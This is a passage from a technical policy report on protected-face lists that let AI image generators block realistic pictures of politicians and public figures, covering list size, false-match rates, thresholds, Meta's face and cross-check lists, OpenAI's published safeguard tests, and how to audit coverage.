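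The court could make this simpler by asking candidates on the registration form whether they want image companies to block realistic pictures of them. The form already lets candidates choose whether to publish their sexual orientation. A first-time candidate for state deputy could get the same protection as a presidential candidate by ticking a box. Candidates who wanted to use AI-generated pictures of themselves in their campaigns could leave it blank.

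## Setting the size of the list

The world's national legislators and the candidates in Brazil's 2026 election, both from the earlier examples, would alone take about 64,000 entries. Each entry protects one more person but also gives the classifier one more chance to mistake an unlisted face for a listed one. Users ask for the most famous people far more often than for anyone else, so listing them protects against many more pictures than listing less famous people does, though every name adds about the same risk of a false match.

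### Two kinds of coverage

Coverage by requests is the share of attempts to depict real people that concern someone on the list. Coverage by people is the share of people at risk of being depicted who are on the list. A short list can have high coverage by requests but very low coverage by people.

To see how far apart they can be, suppose that users ask for pictures of one million different people, and that requests fall as 1/rank. The second most popular person then gets half as many requests as the first, and the hundredth gets a hundredth as many. If the company lists the N most popular of M people, coverage by requests is

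C(N) = (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N) / (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/M)

Each sum is approximately 0.577 plus the natural logarithm of its last rank. If M is one million, the denominator is 14.39. For a list of 1,000 people, the numerator is 7.49, so coverage is 7.49 / 14.39, or 52%. Coverage by people is N / M.

| People on the list | Coverage by requests | Coverage by people |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 52% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 68% | 1% |
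| 100,000 | 84% | 10% |

Making the list ten times longer adds only 16 percentage points to coverage by requests each time.

This is an illustration, and image companies do not seem to have published the figures needed to test it. OpenAI's count of 250,000 rejected requests before the 2024 election covered only five politicians. Microsoft's ranking of a million people by web mentions gives the 1/rank rule some support. If the top person had a million mentions and the number fell as 1/rank, the person in 100,000th place would have 10, which fits the finding that over 90% of the people had fewer than 30. But web mentions may not match image requests, since people may write about a central banker far more often than they ask for a picture of one.

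The result depends heavily on how steeply requests fall with rank. The top 1,000 people would draw 21% of requests if requests fell as 1/rank^0.8, but 82% if they fell as 1/rank^1.2. A company should therefore fit the curve to its own request logs before choosing the list's length.

Measuring coverage by requests also gives a harmless picture the same weight as a dangerous one. A first-time candidate may be the subject of only three requests in a year, but one of them could be for a forged arrest photograph.

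### How false matches grow with length

In *Face Recognition*, a set of NIST slides, Grother (2026) describes a casino that checks its visitors against a list of 500 known cheats. The software has a one-in-a-million chance of confusing a visitor with any given cheat. Across all 500, the chance of a false alarm is about 1 in 2,000 per visitor, so the casino can expect five false alarms on a day with 10,000 visitors.

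The same reasoning applies to a likeness classifier. Let f be the chance that an unlisted face falsely matches one listed person. The chance that it does not match that person is 1 − f, and the chance that it matches none of N people is (1 − f)^N. The chance of at least one false match is therefore

F = 1 − (1 − f)^N

When N × f is small, F is almost exactly N × f, so a list ten times longer produces about ten times as many false matches. With f at one in a million, F is 0.1% for 1,000 names, 1% for 10,000 and 9.5% for 100,000. The last figure is below 10% because some faces match two or more listed people, and the system can block a picture only once.

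As in the Kenyan example, the people falsely matched are mainly those who resemble someone listed. NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* extends the formula to a list made up of several groups, each with its own value of f. Its example is a list of 100,000 people, with 20,000 from one group and 80,000 from another. People in the smaller group falsely match each other at a rate of 1 in 100,000, and people in the larger group at 1 in 10 million. Nobody matches across groups. A stranger from the smaller group then has about a 20% chance of a false match, compared with 0.8% for one from the larger group.

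Pictures with several faces are riskier too. If a picture shows m unlisted faces, the exponent becomes N × m. With a list of 10,000 names, the chance of a false match rises from 1% for a single face to 18% for a street scene with 20 passers-by. A company could reduce this risk by ignoring faces too small for a viewer to recognise.

### What share of blocks would be correct

Suppose users make a million pictures with one face each, and 26,000 of them show public figures (2.6%, the upper limit from OpenAI's 2023 trial). Suppose also that requests for these people follow the 1/rank rule, that the classifier catches 95% of listed faces, and that f is one in a million.

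With a list of 10,000 people, 17,680 of the 26,000 pictures (68%) show someone listed, and the classifier catches 16,800 of them. The other 982,320 of the million pictures in total show unlisted faces, and the classifier falsely matches about 1% of these, or 9,770.

| People on the list | Correct blocks | False blocks | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12,850 | 990 | 93% |
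| 10,000 | 16,800 | 9,770 | 63% |
| 100,000 | 20,750 | 93,090 | 18% |

Going from 1,000 names to 100,000 adds 7,900 correct blocks and 92,100 false ones, or about 12 false blocks for each extra correct one.

The same numbers give a limit on how many names are worth adding. The person at rank r appears in about 1,800 / r of the million pictures, and the classifier would catch about 1,700 / r of those. Listing that person also causes about one false block, whatever the rank. Beyond about rank 1,700, each new name therefore causes more false blocks than correct ones. If the company considers a missed likeness ten times as bad as a false block, the limit moves to about rank 18,000.

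The harm from a false block depends on where the face came from. If the generator invented the face, the system can discard the picture and draw another with a different face. Even with 100,000 names on the list, two false matches in a row would happen less than 1% of the time, and the user might notice only a short delay. Redrawing doesn't help a user who uploads a selfie and happens to look like a listed actor, because every new picture will show the same face. The company could accept a fairly high false match rate for invented faces and set a much lower one for uploads.

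### What a stricter threshold costs

Grother says the usual remedy for a longer list is to raise the match threshold. To keep its overall false match rate at 0.1%, a company that moves from 1,000 names to 100,000 must make f, the false match rate per comparison, a hundred times smaller. The higher threshold will make the classifier miss more pictures of the people the company wants to protect.

How many more depends on the software. Suppose, for example, that the scores for strangers and the scores for true likenesses follow bell curves with the same spread, and that the classifier catches 95% of listed faces when f is one in a million.

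| People on the list | f needed for 0.1% false matches | Listed faces caught | Correct blocks per million pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | 95% | 12,850 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10 million | 88% | 15,640 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 100 million | 78% | 17,130 |

False blocks stay at about 980 in each row. The longest list still gives the most correct blocks, so a company that can tune its threshold has less reason to avoid a long list than the previous table suggests. But a longer list also weakens protection for the people users ask for most. With 100,000 names, the classifier would miss about 2,250 more pictures of the top 1,000 people than it would if only they were listed. That may be a bad trade if those people include a president and the main opposition candidate.

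### Look-alikes and the formula

The formula assumes that every comparison with a stranger has the same chance of error, independent of the other comparisons. But a man who resembles one listed actor may well resemble three others, because the actors resemble each other. The formula therefore overestimates the number of blocked pictures, since a picture with several false matches is blocked only once.

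Overlaps also concentrate the errors. If the formula gives a false match rate of 1%, that could mean that everyone loses one picture in a hundred, or that one person in a hundred loses every picture. The average is the same in both cases, but the second is much worse for the people affected. Identical twins are the extreme case. Grother's slides show that software generally scores them as the same person, so listing an actor who has an identical twin in practice lists the twin too. The slides put identical twins at 0.7% of the US population.

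Research on gallery size (the number of faces that software searches) supports one part of the formula, that f need not change as the list grows. *Biometric Performance as a Function of Gallery Size* (Friedman, Djanian and colleagues, 2020) used artificial data for up to 100,000 people and police photographs of about 13,000. The error rates for pairs of faces stayed stable at every size, but the chance that the right person came first in a search fell as the gallery grew. In one artificial test, it dropped from about 58% with 1,000 people to under 15% with 64,000, roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of the size.

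That fall matters less to a likeness classifier than to the police. If a picture of one listed singer scores highest against a different listed singer, the system still blocks it. The mistake matters only when the rules differ between people, for example if one singer has agreed to appear in users' pictures and the other has not.

In *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images*, Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues (2026) used police photographs of Black men to measure how similar a man's closest look-alike is. They searched for eight men in galleries of 500, 5,000 and about 24,000 images, leaving out all pictures of the man himself. As the galleries grew, the average similarity of the highest-scoring stranger rose from 0.18 to 0.25 and then to 0.41.

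The look-alikes also sometimes fooled people. A group of 104 students studied photographs of one of the men and then looked at a line-up of six faces. When the line-up contained a look-alike, they picked him in 8% of trials if he came from the gallery of 500, 9% if he came from the gallery of 5,000, and 20% if he came from the gallery of 24,000.

The jump at the largest size is bigger than simple chance would predict. If scores followed a bell curve and the comparisons were independent, the top score should have risen more in the tenfold step from 500 to 5,000 than in the fivefold step to 24,000, but it rose less than half as much. With only eight men, this could be luck. The largest gallery also came from a later version of the photograph collection, and any mislabelled pictures of the same man would have pushed the score up. Still, a company that tests its classifier on a list of 5,000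 should not assume that the formula will be right for 24,000.

According to NIST, a significant minority of search algorithms depart from the formula in the other direction, adjusting their scores so that the false match rate stays roughly constant as the gallery grows. To do this, an algorithm has to require stronger evidence for each match in a larger gallery, so it probably misses more true matches, much as it would with a stricter threshold.

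### What current tests of face search show

The best current software handles lists far longer than any discussed here. NIST still runs its search test, with galleries of up to 12 million people. ID Tech Wire's *NIST’s Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) reported that leading algorithms missed 0.11% to 0.15% of people while giving false positives in 0.1% of searches. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a French vendor, announced in August that it had come first in most of the test's scenarios, including the search of 12 million police photographs. It also said it had cut its errors on border photographs by more than 40% since 2025, but gave no absolute error rates.

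Grother added his own 2004 portrait to a gallery of 12 million other people and had ten algorithms search for it using earlier and later pictures of him. The algorithms ranked him first even for some photographs taken in shadow or with his head turned 90 degrees.

If an algorithm gave false alarms in 0.1% of searches of 12 million people, f would be about 1 in 12 billion by the formula. A list of 100,000 would then cause a false match in fewer than 1 in 100,000 pictures. For good photographs, the value of one in a million in the examples above is therefore very pessimistic, and a company with leading software could protect every legislator and candidate in the world with few false matches.

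### Why generated faces may be harder

Grother says that face search will succeed every time under certain conditions, one of which is that nobody has manipulated the image. A generated likeness doesn't meet that condition. To catch a face that is slightly wrong but still convincing, the company has to set a lower threshold than it would for photographs, which raises f.

There seems to be no public test of this for image generators, but a study of damaged photographs gives some idea of the size of the effect. In *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching*, Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues (2026) used good police photographs to set a threshold of 0.495, at which the software recognised 99.8% of people in the gallery. When the researchers shrank the searched faces to 18 by 18 pixels and enlarged them again, it recognised 33%, and at 14 by 14 pixels, 0.9%.

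The researchers then worked out the threshold that best balanced the two kinds of error in each case. For a list of 12,500 people, it was 0.495 with good photographs and 0.322 with the worst ones. The length of the list affected the threshold much less than photo quality did. With good photographs, the best threshold for 2,500 people was 0.472.

Solving the formula for f using their results gives a rough value for each kind of image, with 12,500 people listed and the best threshold for that kind.

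| Searched image | Listed people recognised | Unlisted people wrongly matched | Implied f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good photograph | 99.8% | 0.2% | 1 in 6 million |
| Shrunk to 18 × 18 pixels | 89.5% | 10.6% | 1 in 110,000 |
| Shrunk to 14 × 14 pixels | 64.1% | 34.6% | 1 in 29,000 |

Everyone in this test was a Black man, so confusion was more likely than on a mixed list, and the first row is based on only a handful of errors. Still, the error rates vary widely with image quality. In the earlier example of a million pictures and 10,000 names, about 92% of blocks would be correct at the rates for good photographs, and about 16% at the rates for 18-pixel faces. Whether a list of 10,000 is practical depends mostly on whether generated faces are more like the good photographs or the 18-pixel faces.

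False matches on small faces are a second problem. Grother shows a comparison in which a face of 32 by 24 pixels scores high against the wrong person. Some software also makes more false matches when a head is turned. A generated picture of a crowd contains many small or turned faces.

Image generators sometimes draw famous faces by accident, so the faces they invent may match celebrities more often than real strangers' faces do. NIST's tests would not reveal this because they use photographs of real people.

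Some of these may not be errors. If an invented face looks so much like an actor that both the classifier and most viewers identify it as the actor, the actor has reason to want it blocked, even though the user never asked for a likeness. A company should count such cases separately from selfies that the classifier wrongly blocks. Otherwise it may raise the threshold to remove "false" matches that its users would see as real likenesses.

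### Different thresholds for different people

A company can sort people into tiers with different thresholds, accepting a higher risk of false matches for those whose fakes would be most common or most harmful. Suppose it does this with the list of 100,000, under the same bell-curve assumption.

| Tier | People | f | Listed faces caught | False matches added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most requested | 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | 95% | 0.10% |
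| Next | 9,000 | 1 in 10 million | 88% | 0.09% |
| Everyone else | 90,000 | 1 in 100 million | 78% | 0.09% |

In a million pictures, this list would produce about 19,790 correct blocks and 2,740 false ones, so 88% would be correct. With one threshold at f = 1 in a million, the same 100,000 names gave 20,750 correct blocks and 93,090 false ones. Using tiers removes 97% of the false blocks but also about 5% of the correct ones.

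The example sorts people by popularity because that is easy to calculate, but sorting by risk makes more sense. A candidate for Congress may belong in the top tier for the month before the vote, while a retired footballer who appears in many more requests may not. If the company used popularity alone, it would give film stars the best protection and local politicians the worst.

Tiers also work with setting a separate threshold for each listed person from strangers' scores. The company would choose the target rate based on the person's tier. It can check a rate of 1 in 100 million for the bottom tier as a whole, since comparing 90,000 people with 10,000 strangers gives 900 million comparisons. But checking that rate directly for one person would take at least 100 million strangers' faces, so the company would have to extrapolate to set individual thresholds in that tier.

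### Several photographs of each person

More reference photographs help the classifier recognise a listed person in unusual conditions. In the test by Pangelinan and colleagues, using four photographs per person instead of one raised the share of listed people recognised at 18 by 18 pixels from 23% to 44%, with the threshold fixed at 0.495.

Each added photograph also gives a stranger another chance to match. If the system uses the best score among four photographs, f can be four times as high, but the increase is usually smaller because photographs of one person resemble each other. In the same test, the best threshold for good photographs rose from 0.455 with one photograph per person to 0.519 with four. A company that adds photographs without raising the threshold will get more false blocks.

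Averaging each person's templates, instead of storing them all, would leave one template per person on the list. *Watchlist Challenge* (Kasım, Boult and colleagues, 2024) reports a competition to find 1,000 listed students among passers-by on a campus, with ten photographs of each student. The organisers' baseline system averaged the ten templates, while another team kept them all and used the highest score. The organisers concluded that telling listed people from strangers still needed improvement.

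All ten photographs of each student came from a single sequence, so they may have added little variety. For a politician, three photographs taken over ten years, with and without glasses, would probably be more useful than ten from the same press conference.

### A second check before blocking

The first comparison can be fast and lenient if a slower check follows it. Only a small share of pictures would reach the slower check, so the company could use more computing power on each one.

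One such check works only if the company has kept a separate template for each photograph of a listed person instead of averaging them. If the match is real, all of the person's photographs should score well, but if a stranger has matched by accident, the cause may be a detail of one photograph, such as the lighting or a beard, and the others should score much lower. Bhatta, Dhakal and colleagues (2025), in *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?*, trained a small neural network to predict whether the top match in a search is real from the ranks of three other photographs of the same person. They found that it worked with recent face matchers, even on blurred images, but much less well with an older one.

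Another check is to require several matchers to agree. Pangelinan and colleagues trained ten copies of one matcher from different starting points, and accepted a match only if all ten ranked the same person first. A listed person's own photograph should rank first every time, while an unlisted person's nearest look-alike should vary from copy to copy. With good photographs, all ten agreed for practically every listed person. They also agreed on a wrong person for about 6% of unlisted people, which would mean about 58,000 false blocks in a million pictures if the company used agreement alone.

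Agreement makes more sense as a filter for pictures that have already passed a threshold. If it removed 94% of the false matches on the list of 10,000, the 9,770 false blocks would fall to about 590, and 97% of blocks would be correct. That is probably too optimistic, because faces that pass the threshold are the strongest look-alikes, and the ten copies are more likely to agree on them than on an average stranger. The researchers also warn that a larger gallery contains more look-alikes on which the copies could agree by coincidence, and their largest gallery had only about 13,000 people.

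Human reviewers would be a weak second check even if users were willing to wait. In the test by Argueta and colleagues, participants who saw line-ups with look-alikes from the largest gallery correctly said that the man was absent only 37.5% of the time. According to Grother, people may do better than software when they know the person well, so reviewers could help with appeals about a famous singer but not with those about an obscure deputy minister.

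The rest of the request may be better evidence than a second look at the face. If the prompt names the singer whom the face matches, the match is very probably right, and a moderate score should be enough to block the picture. If the prompt asks for a baker in a village shop, the company could require a much higher score before blocking, though it should still block a near-perfect likeness.

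## Maintaining the list and testing its coverage

Any protected list goes out of date. Ministers resign, actors age, and an unknown person can become famous within a month. A company needs a routine for adding, correcting and removing entries, and a way to find out who is missing from the list.

Image companies have published very little about such routines. In 2023, OpenAI said its blocklists drew on its work on DALL·E 2, its own search for risks and results from early users. It promised to update a separate blocklist of living artists "as required", but did not say who would do this or how often. Meta has published much more about two lists it keeps for other purposes, one of faces and one of accounts.

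### Meta's list of faces

Scammers often put a celebrity's picture in an advertisement to lure people to a fake investment site. Meta's *Testing New Ways to Combat Scams* (2024) describes how the company looks for these advertisements. If its systems flag an advertisement as a possible scam that shows a public figure, software compares the face with that person's Facebook and Instagram profile pictures. If the faces match and Meta confirms the scam, it blocks the advertisement. Meta then deletes the facial data computed from the advertisement.

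Meta's list began with about 50,000 public figures, according to The Star's *Facebook owner Meta restarts facial recognition tech in 'celeb-bait' crackdown* (2024). By September 2025, it had nearly 500,000. Meta notifies people when it enrols them and lets them opt out, except in the UK and the EU, where it offered the protection as opt-in after talks with regulators.

An image company could not simply copy a list this long, because at the earlier false match rate of one in a million per comparison, 500,000 entries would falsely match about 39% of strangers' faces. False matches are less of a problem for Meta because it checks only advertisements it already suspects, and a match alone does not block anything.

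Profile pictures are convenient reference photographs because the person chose them and may update them as they age. But a profile picture can also show a dog, a party logo or the person's children, and some people have no account. Scammers also run impostor accounts, so the company must confirm that an account is genuine before using its photograph.

Meta said that face matching more than doubled the number of celebrity scam advertisements it caught in testing. User reports of such advertisements fell by 22% in the first half of 2025, but Meta had introduced several measures by then, so face matching may not have caused the whole drop.

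### The life of one entry

Suppose a Kenyan radio presenter wins a seat in parliament. An image company that protects national legislators could handle her entry like this:

1. **Proposal:** An employee proposes all the new members together, and records the reason for each entry and the source of the name.
2. **Identity check:** The employee confirms that the presenter and the new member are the same person, and stores her legal name, her radio name and their spellings under one identifier.
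3. **Photographs:** Someone who knows Kenyan politics picks three photographs from different years. The company keeps a fourth off the list, to use in later tests.
4. **Approval:** A second employee checks the entry against the company's criteria and looks at the photographs.
5. **Notice:** The company tells her that she is on the list, shows her the photographs and explains how to correct the entry or leave.
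6. **Review:** An employee looks at the entry once a year, and whenever something important changes.
7. **Correction:** If she reports a wrong photograph, the company replaces it, recomputes the template and checks whether the old one blocked other people's pictures.
8. **Removal:** After she leaves office and any waiting period ends, the company deletes her photographs and template. It keeps only the dates and the reason, so that an auditor can later see who had protection and when.

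Reviewing 100,000 entries a year at ten minutes each would take about 16,700 hours, which is the work of only nine or ten full-time employees.

The company also has to decide what happens when a review is late. If entries expire automatically, a senator could lose protection because an employee was ill. If they never expire, the list accumulates people who have left office, such as former deputy ministers, and each adds a small risk of false matches. A reasonable compromise is to keep an overdue entry for another three months and alert a manager.

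Some events should prompt an update without waiting for the yearly review.

| Event | What the company does | How it finds out |
|---|---|---|
| Election or appointment | Adds the person, or changes a candidate's category | Official registers |
| Resignation or defeat | Sets a removal date | Official registers and news |
| Sudden fame | Adds a temporary entry | Jumps in page views, news coverage or requests |
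| Change of appearance | Adds a new photograph and keeps the old ones | Lower match scores on recent press photographs |
| Change of name | Adds the new name and keeps the old one | News, or the person |
| Objection or new consent | Changes what users may make | The person or an agent |
| Death | Starts the fixed period of protection after death | News or the family |
| New face-matching software | Recomputes every template and resets the thresholds | Its own engineers |

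Changes in appearance are easy to miss because nobody announces them. The company could regularly compare new press photographs of listed people with their templates. If a politician has lost weight and grown a beard, the match score may drop close to the threshold, and an employee can then add a newer picture. Old photographs remain useful because users may ask for a picture of the politician at 30.

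### Who can do the work

A company's own staff can see the request logs and fix mistakes quickly. But they also have a reason to list whoever is likely to cause the company trouble, so a famous actor with a union will be listed sooner than a provincial journalist.

A face-recognition supplier may already have photographs of 100,000 celebrities, as Amazon does, and buying access to the supplier's list saves months of work. But the supplier mainly wants to sell the same list to many customers, and a list built for searching films and sports footage will probably contain more footballers than election officials. The image company should also insist on seeing the photographs, because otherwise it cannot tell whether an entry shows the right person.

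Talent agencies know their clients' faces, stage names and wishes, but they work for those clients. An agency has no reason to propose singers it doesn't represent for the list, and little reason to care if a block also stops harmless jokes. It may also want its clients protected so that it can sell licences to use their likenesses.

Electoral bodies have the most complete records of candidates and a duty to treat rivals equally, at least in countries with fair elections. However, they do not keep records of celebrities or journalists, and they usually have no duty to help a foreign software company.

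The company could sensibly take politicians' names from official records, let agencies propose their clients, and have staff or local organisations look for everyone else. Its employees should still approve each entry, because otherwise an agency could list a client's critic or a government could leave out an opponent.

### What happened with Meta's secret list

Meta's other list shows what can happen when a company chooses important people in private. Since 2013, Meta has given some users' posts extra human review before removing them for breaking its rules, under a programme now called cross-check. In September 2021, the Wall Street Journal described the programme using documents from Frances Haugen, a former employee. Meta then asked for advice from the Oversight Board, a body set up to hold it accountable for its content decisions.

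Cross-check and a likeness classifier's protected list both give selected people a benefit that others do not get, and outsiders cannot easily see whom the company selected. Cross-check protects what people post, so a mistake can leave a harmful post online, whereas a mistake in a list of protected faces can block a harmless picture or let a fake through.

Until September 2020, most Meta employees could add a name to the company's cross-check list, according to *Reviewing high-impact content accurately via our cross-check system*. After that, any employee could propose a name, but only a designated group could add it. In October 2021, the list had about 660,000 entries.

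The Oversight Board's *Policy advisory opinion on Meta’s cross-check program*, published in December 2022, found that the criteria for inclusion were clearest for people with power or money. Meta had a dedicated team to enrol all eligible government officials, and one criterion for businesses was how much revenue they generated. Meta also considered how senior an executive would have to deal with a mistake. It had no comprehensive system for finding journalists, human rights defenders or civil society figures, and relied on scattered decisions by employees who knew each market.

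An image company could easily drift into the same habit. If it adds people mainly after complaints, the list will gradually fill with people who know how to reach its executives.

The list also overrepresented the United States and Canada, which had 9% of Facebook's monthly users but 20% of the entries. Of the posts reviewed because of the list, 42% came from these two countries. Revenue per user there was about three times that in Europe and 12 times that in Asia-Pacific. The Oversight Board concluded that users in lucrative markets got more protection. Some of the imbalance could have an innocent cause, such as more public figures having accounts in the two countries, but the Board did not get enough data to check.

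The Oversight Board repeatedly asked Meta for the list of users in its cross-check program. Meta refused, citing users' privacy, and after almost five months supplied limited information about each entry without names. A quarter of the Instagram accounts gave no specific country or language in their settings, and Meta classed them as neither "civic" nor business partners, so the Board learned little more than that they existed. The Board therefore could not tell whether dissidents in a given country had the same protection as its ministers. Meta also gave the Board no evidence that it tracked whether cross-check made its decisions more accurate.

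### How Meta responded

The Board made 32 recommendations. Meta agreed to carry out 11 fully and 15 in part, said it would assess one, and rejected five. Seven of the 32 would also make sense for a protected list.

| Recommendation | Meta's reply |
|---|---|
| Publish clear criteria | In part: it publishes categories, but not detailed criteria that people could exploit |
| Let people apply | No: too many unsuitable applications and attempts to game the system |
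| Let civil society groups nominate people | In part: it would explore a formal process |
| Require more than one employee to add an entry | In part: more audits and quality checks, but no second approver |
| Review every entry at least yearly | In part: yearly for most, every three years for some former officials and other influential people |
| Publicly mark officials, candidates and business partners | No: it could make them targets |
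| Tell people they are listed and let them decline | Under assessment, with no plan to notify them directly |

Meta argued that a second approver would take staff away from urgent cases and slow additions in a crisis. An image company could avoid the delay by letting one employee add a temporary entry that lapses after two weeks unless a second employee approves it. Having two people check every entry would require about ten reviewers on top of the nine or ten estimated earlier, which a large company can afford.

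Some of Meta's other practices are worth copying. If it lists one of a government's national ministries, it aims to list them all. It also said it might remove people added for a particular event, such as Olympic athletes, soon after the event ended.

By late 2024, Meta had a standard process through which its human rights and outreach teams could nominate people, including before elections. Meta said it could not publish the number added this way. It had also moved its regional teams to reviewing posts, and they no longer had the capacity to search regularly for new entries. People without contacts at the company depend most on these searches.

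According to Turner (2025), in *H1 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, Meta's cross-check teams asked the Board in March 2025 how to extend coverage to more users. One result was more investment in a system that reviews a post several times based on features such as reach and potential for harm. An image company could similarly add checks that depend on the picture, such as blocking any realistic arrest scene made from an uploaded photograph.

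### Should a company publish its protected list?

Publishing the names would make omissions visible. A candidate's campaign could see that the company had listed the incumbent but not the challenger, and researchers could calculate what share of the people listed were from Africa. Voters could also learn that a president had asked for protection from realistic satire, which they have a fair interest in knowing.

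Keeping the list secret also protects less than it seems to, because anyone can ask the generator for a realistic picture of a senator and see whether it refuses. A single result is ambiguous, since a refusal might come from another filter, but repeated attempts would give a good idea of whether the senator is protected.

The strongest reason to keep the list secret is that publishing it would show who is unprotected. Someone who wants to humiliate a local politician could use it to choose a target. Testing names individually is slower, and the company may notice a user who tries hundreds. An entry can also reveal something private, for example if a woman asked for protection because a former partner was making fake pictures of her.

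Meta's reasons for keeping its cross-check list secret apply less well to a list of protected faces. Meta feared that people who knew they were on the cross-check list might post more harmful material, and that attackers might target their accounts. Being on a list of protected faces does not let a person break rules or make their account more useful to an attacker. Meta notifies people on its list of faces, but not those on its cross-check list.

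The best solution is probably to publish part of the list. A company could name the offices it covers, such as every seat in a national parliament, and say when it last updated the list. Anyone could then check those entries against public records. For celebrities and people who asked to join, the company could publish only totals by country, occupation and sex.

People should also be able to find out whether they are listed. For its cross-check program, Meta provides a form for asking not to be listed, but does not confirm whether someone was on the list or has been removed. An image company should answer after checking the person's identity, so that a stalker cannot look up a victim. An independent auditor should have access to the full list under a confidentiality agreement.

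### What the DALL·E 3 tests could measure

Even a complete list does not guarantee protection, because the software may miss some people on it. OpenAI's two tests of DALL·E 3 in 2023 are still among the few published measurements of how often an image generator produces public figures.

In the first test, with GPT-4's 500 prompts, the share of pictures showing public figures fell from 2.5% to zero after OpenAI added safeguards. But a score of zero does not mean that the true rate was zero. If the system fails on a share p of prompts, the chance that 500 independent prompts produce no failure is (1 − p)^500. Setting this to 5% gives

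p = 1 − 0.05^(1/500) ≈ 0.006

A system that failed on 0.6% of such prompts would therefore still have had a one-in-twenty chance of a perfect score. (Dividing three by the number of prompts gives a quick approximation of this failure rate.) Before the 2024 election, ChatGPT rejected 250,000 requests for images of five American politicians. At a 0.6% failure rate, about 1,500 more would have succeeded. The real number was probably lower, since those five were among the easiest people to put on a blocklist.

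The limit could also be higher than 0.6% for pictures that users received. OpenAI reported the share of generated images, and a refused prompt may generate none. It did not say how many of the first 500 prompts were refused.

OpenAI did give those numbers for the second test. ChatGPT refused 33.8% of the 500 prompts from the user trial and the image system blocked another 29.0%, which leaves about 186 prompts that produced a picture. Public figures appeared for about 0.7% of the 500 prompts, or three or four, which is about 2% of the pictures.

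This second test was more realistic than the first because it used real requests. But OpenAI had also used what it learned from the trial to extend its blocklist, so the system may have done better on these prompts than it would have on new ones.

A more serious weakness, described earlier, is that GPT-4 named the faces in both tests, so people whose faces it did not recognise could go uncounted, including politicians whose names it had learned from text. Human reviewers checked the faces GPT-4 had labelled, but if they saw only those faces, they could correct wrong names and still have no way to find people GPT-4 had missed.

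A better grader would be told whom the prompt asked for and given a photograph of that person to compare with the generated picture. It could then assess the likeness of a Nepalese minister whose face was not in its training data. Finding accidental likenesses of other people would still require a separate search.

### What OpenAI reported in 2026

In its April 2026 test of Images 2.0, OpenAI had its automated grader judge each picture ten times and used the consensus. This reduces random mistakes but will not help much if the grader does not recognise a face.

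The September 2026 results for Images 2.5 are more detailed in that OpenAI split them by policy area. Fabricated depictions of real people fall under "Other", where OpenAI found that 1.64% of prompts led to a forbidden picture that the safeguards missed. The figure was 1.53% for the second model in the release and 2.08% for Images 2.0.

OpenAI did not publish the number of prompts, but these percentages would fit 15, 14 and 19 failures among about 914 prompts. The category also mixes real people with other subjects. If 90 of the prompts concerned real people, the main model's failure rate for them could be anywhere from zero, if none of its 15 failures showed real people, to 17%, if all of them did.

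OpenAI also did not split the results by kind of person, so they do not show whether the safeguards worked as well for a Kenyan legislator as for an American film star. Because OpenAI designed every prompt to produce a forbidden picture, the test could not measure how often the system blocks harmless pictures.

### Designing a better audit

A good audit would start with people instead of prompts. The auditor should draw names from official records and local sources before seeing the protected list, and group them by role, region and fame. Three roles (office-holders, candidates and people known for other reasons), six regions and three levels of fame would make 54 groups.

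Sixty people per group would be enough for a first audit. The full sample would be 3,240 people, close to the 3,112 prompts in OpenAI's April test. If the system stopped every recognisable picture of all 60 people sampled from a group, the auditor could be 95% confident that it fails for fewer than 5% of the whole group. If it failed for six of the 60, the true failure rate could be between about 4% and 20%, and the auditor should test more people in that group.

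For each person, the auditor would then do the following:

1. Ask the company whether the person was on the list, and since when.
2. Request the same realistic but harmless scene in three ways: with the person's name, with a description that does not include the name, and with an uploaded photograph. If the company's rules allow harmless scenes, the auditor should use a forbidden one in a closed test.
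3. Generate each picture once with the filters off and check whether it looks like the person, using a photograph that is not on the list and reviewers who know the face.
4. Run the filters on the prompt and the same picture, and record which of them, if any, would have stopped it.

Turning off the filters requires the company's help, but it prevents a misleading result. Suppose the generator can draw recognisable pictures of only 24 of the 60 people from their names, and the filters block 18 of those pictures and let six through. The company could say that the system is safe for 54 of 60 people, or 90%, even though the filters blocked only 75% of the recognisable pictures. The other 36 people are protected only because the generator cannot draw them from their names, and an uploaded photograph would remove that protection.

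The sample should include people who are not on the list. Some of them will meet the company's criteria, which means they were left off by mistake. If 70% of eligible people are listed and the classifier catches 90% of those, it protects only 63% of the people it should. A better face matcher could raise that to 70% at most, so the company should first look for the missing names. Others will not meet the criteria, and their results show whether any other safeguard helps them.

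How the auditor combines the groups can change the headline completely. In this invented example, the generator can draw everyone:

| Level of fame | Share of requests | Share of people at risk | Pictures stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 70% | 1% | 95% |
| Medium | 20% | 9% | 80% |
| Low | 10% | 90% | 20% |

The system stops about 85% of pictures when results are weighted by requests, but only about 26% when they are weighted by people. A company will prefer to advertise the higher number, so the auditor should publish both, along with the result and sample size for each group.

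Wrongful blocks need a separate test with larger samples, because they should be rare. To show that the system blocks fewer than 1 in 1,000 harmless pictures from a region, the auditor would need about 3,000 pictures with no wrongful blocks. These should include invented faces and photographs of volunteers. Testing 3,000 volunteers once each is better than testing 30 volunteers a hundred times each, since the system may block every attempt by a few people who resemble a celebrity. The auditor should also test names that ordinary people share with someone on the list, and cartoons that the company's rules allow.

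The auditor should also measure how quickly people gain protection, because a yearly audit would count a candidate as covered even if the company listed them a week after the election. The auditor could pick 50 recent appointments, candidacies and cases of sudden fame, and count the days until each person was protected. The results should include the slowest cases, which an average would hide.

The company should repeat the audit after every major change to the generator, the face matcher or the list, using new names each time. Otherwise it could add the 3,240 people from the first audit to the list and get an excellent score on the second without protecting anyone else.

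## Protecting people who are not on the list

Most people a fake picture could hurt will never qualify for a protected list. They include the town councillor from the earlier examples, local newspaper reporters, tenants' activists, teachers, their pupils and people's former partners. Perhaps only a few hundred people would recognise any one of them, but those people are their neighbours, classmates and employers.

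### Who is harmed

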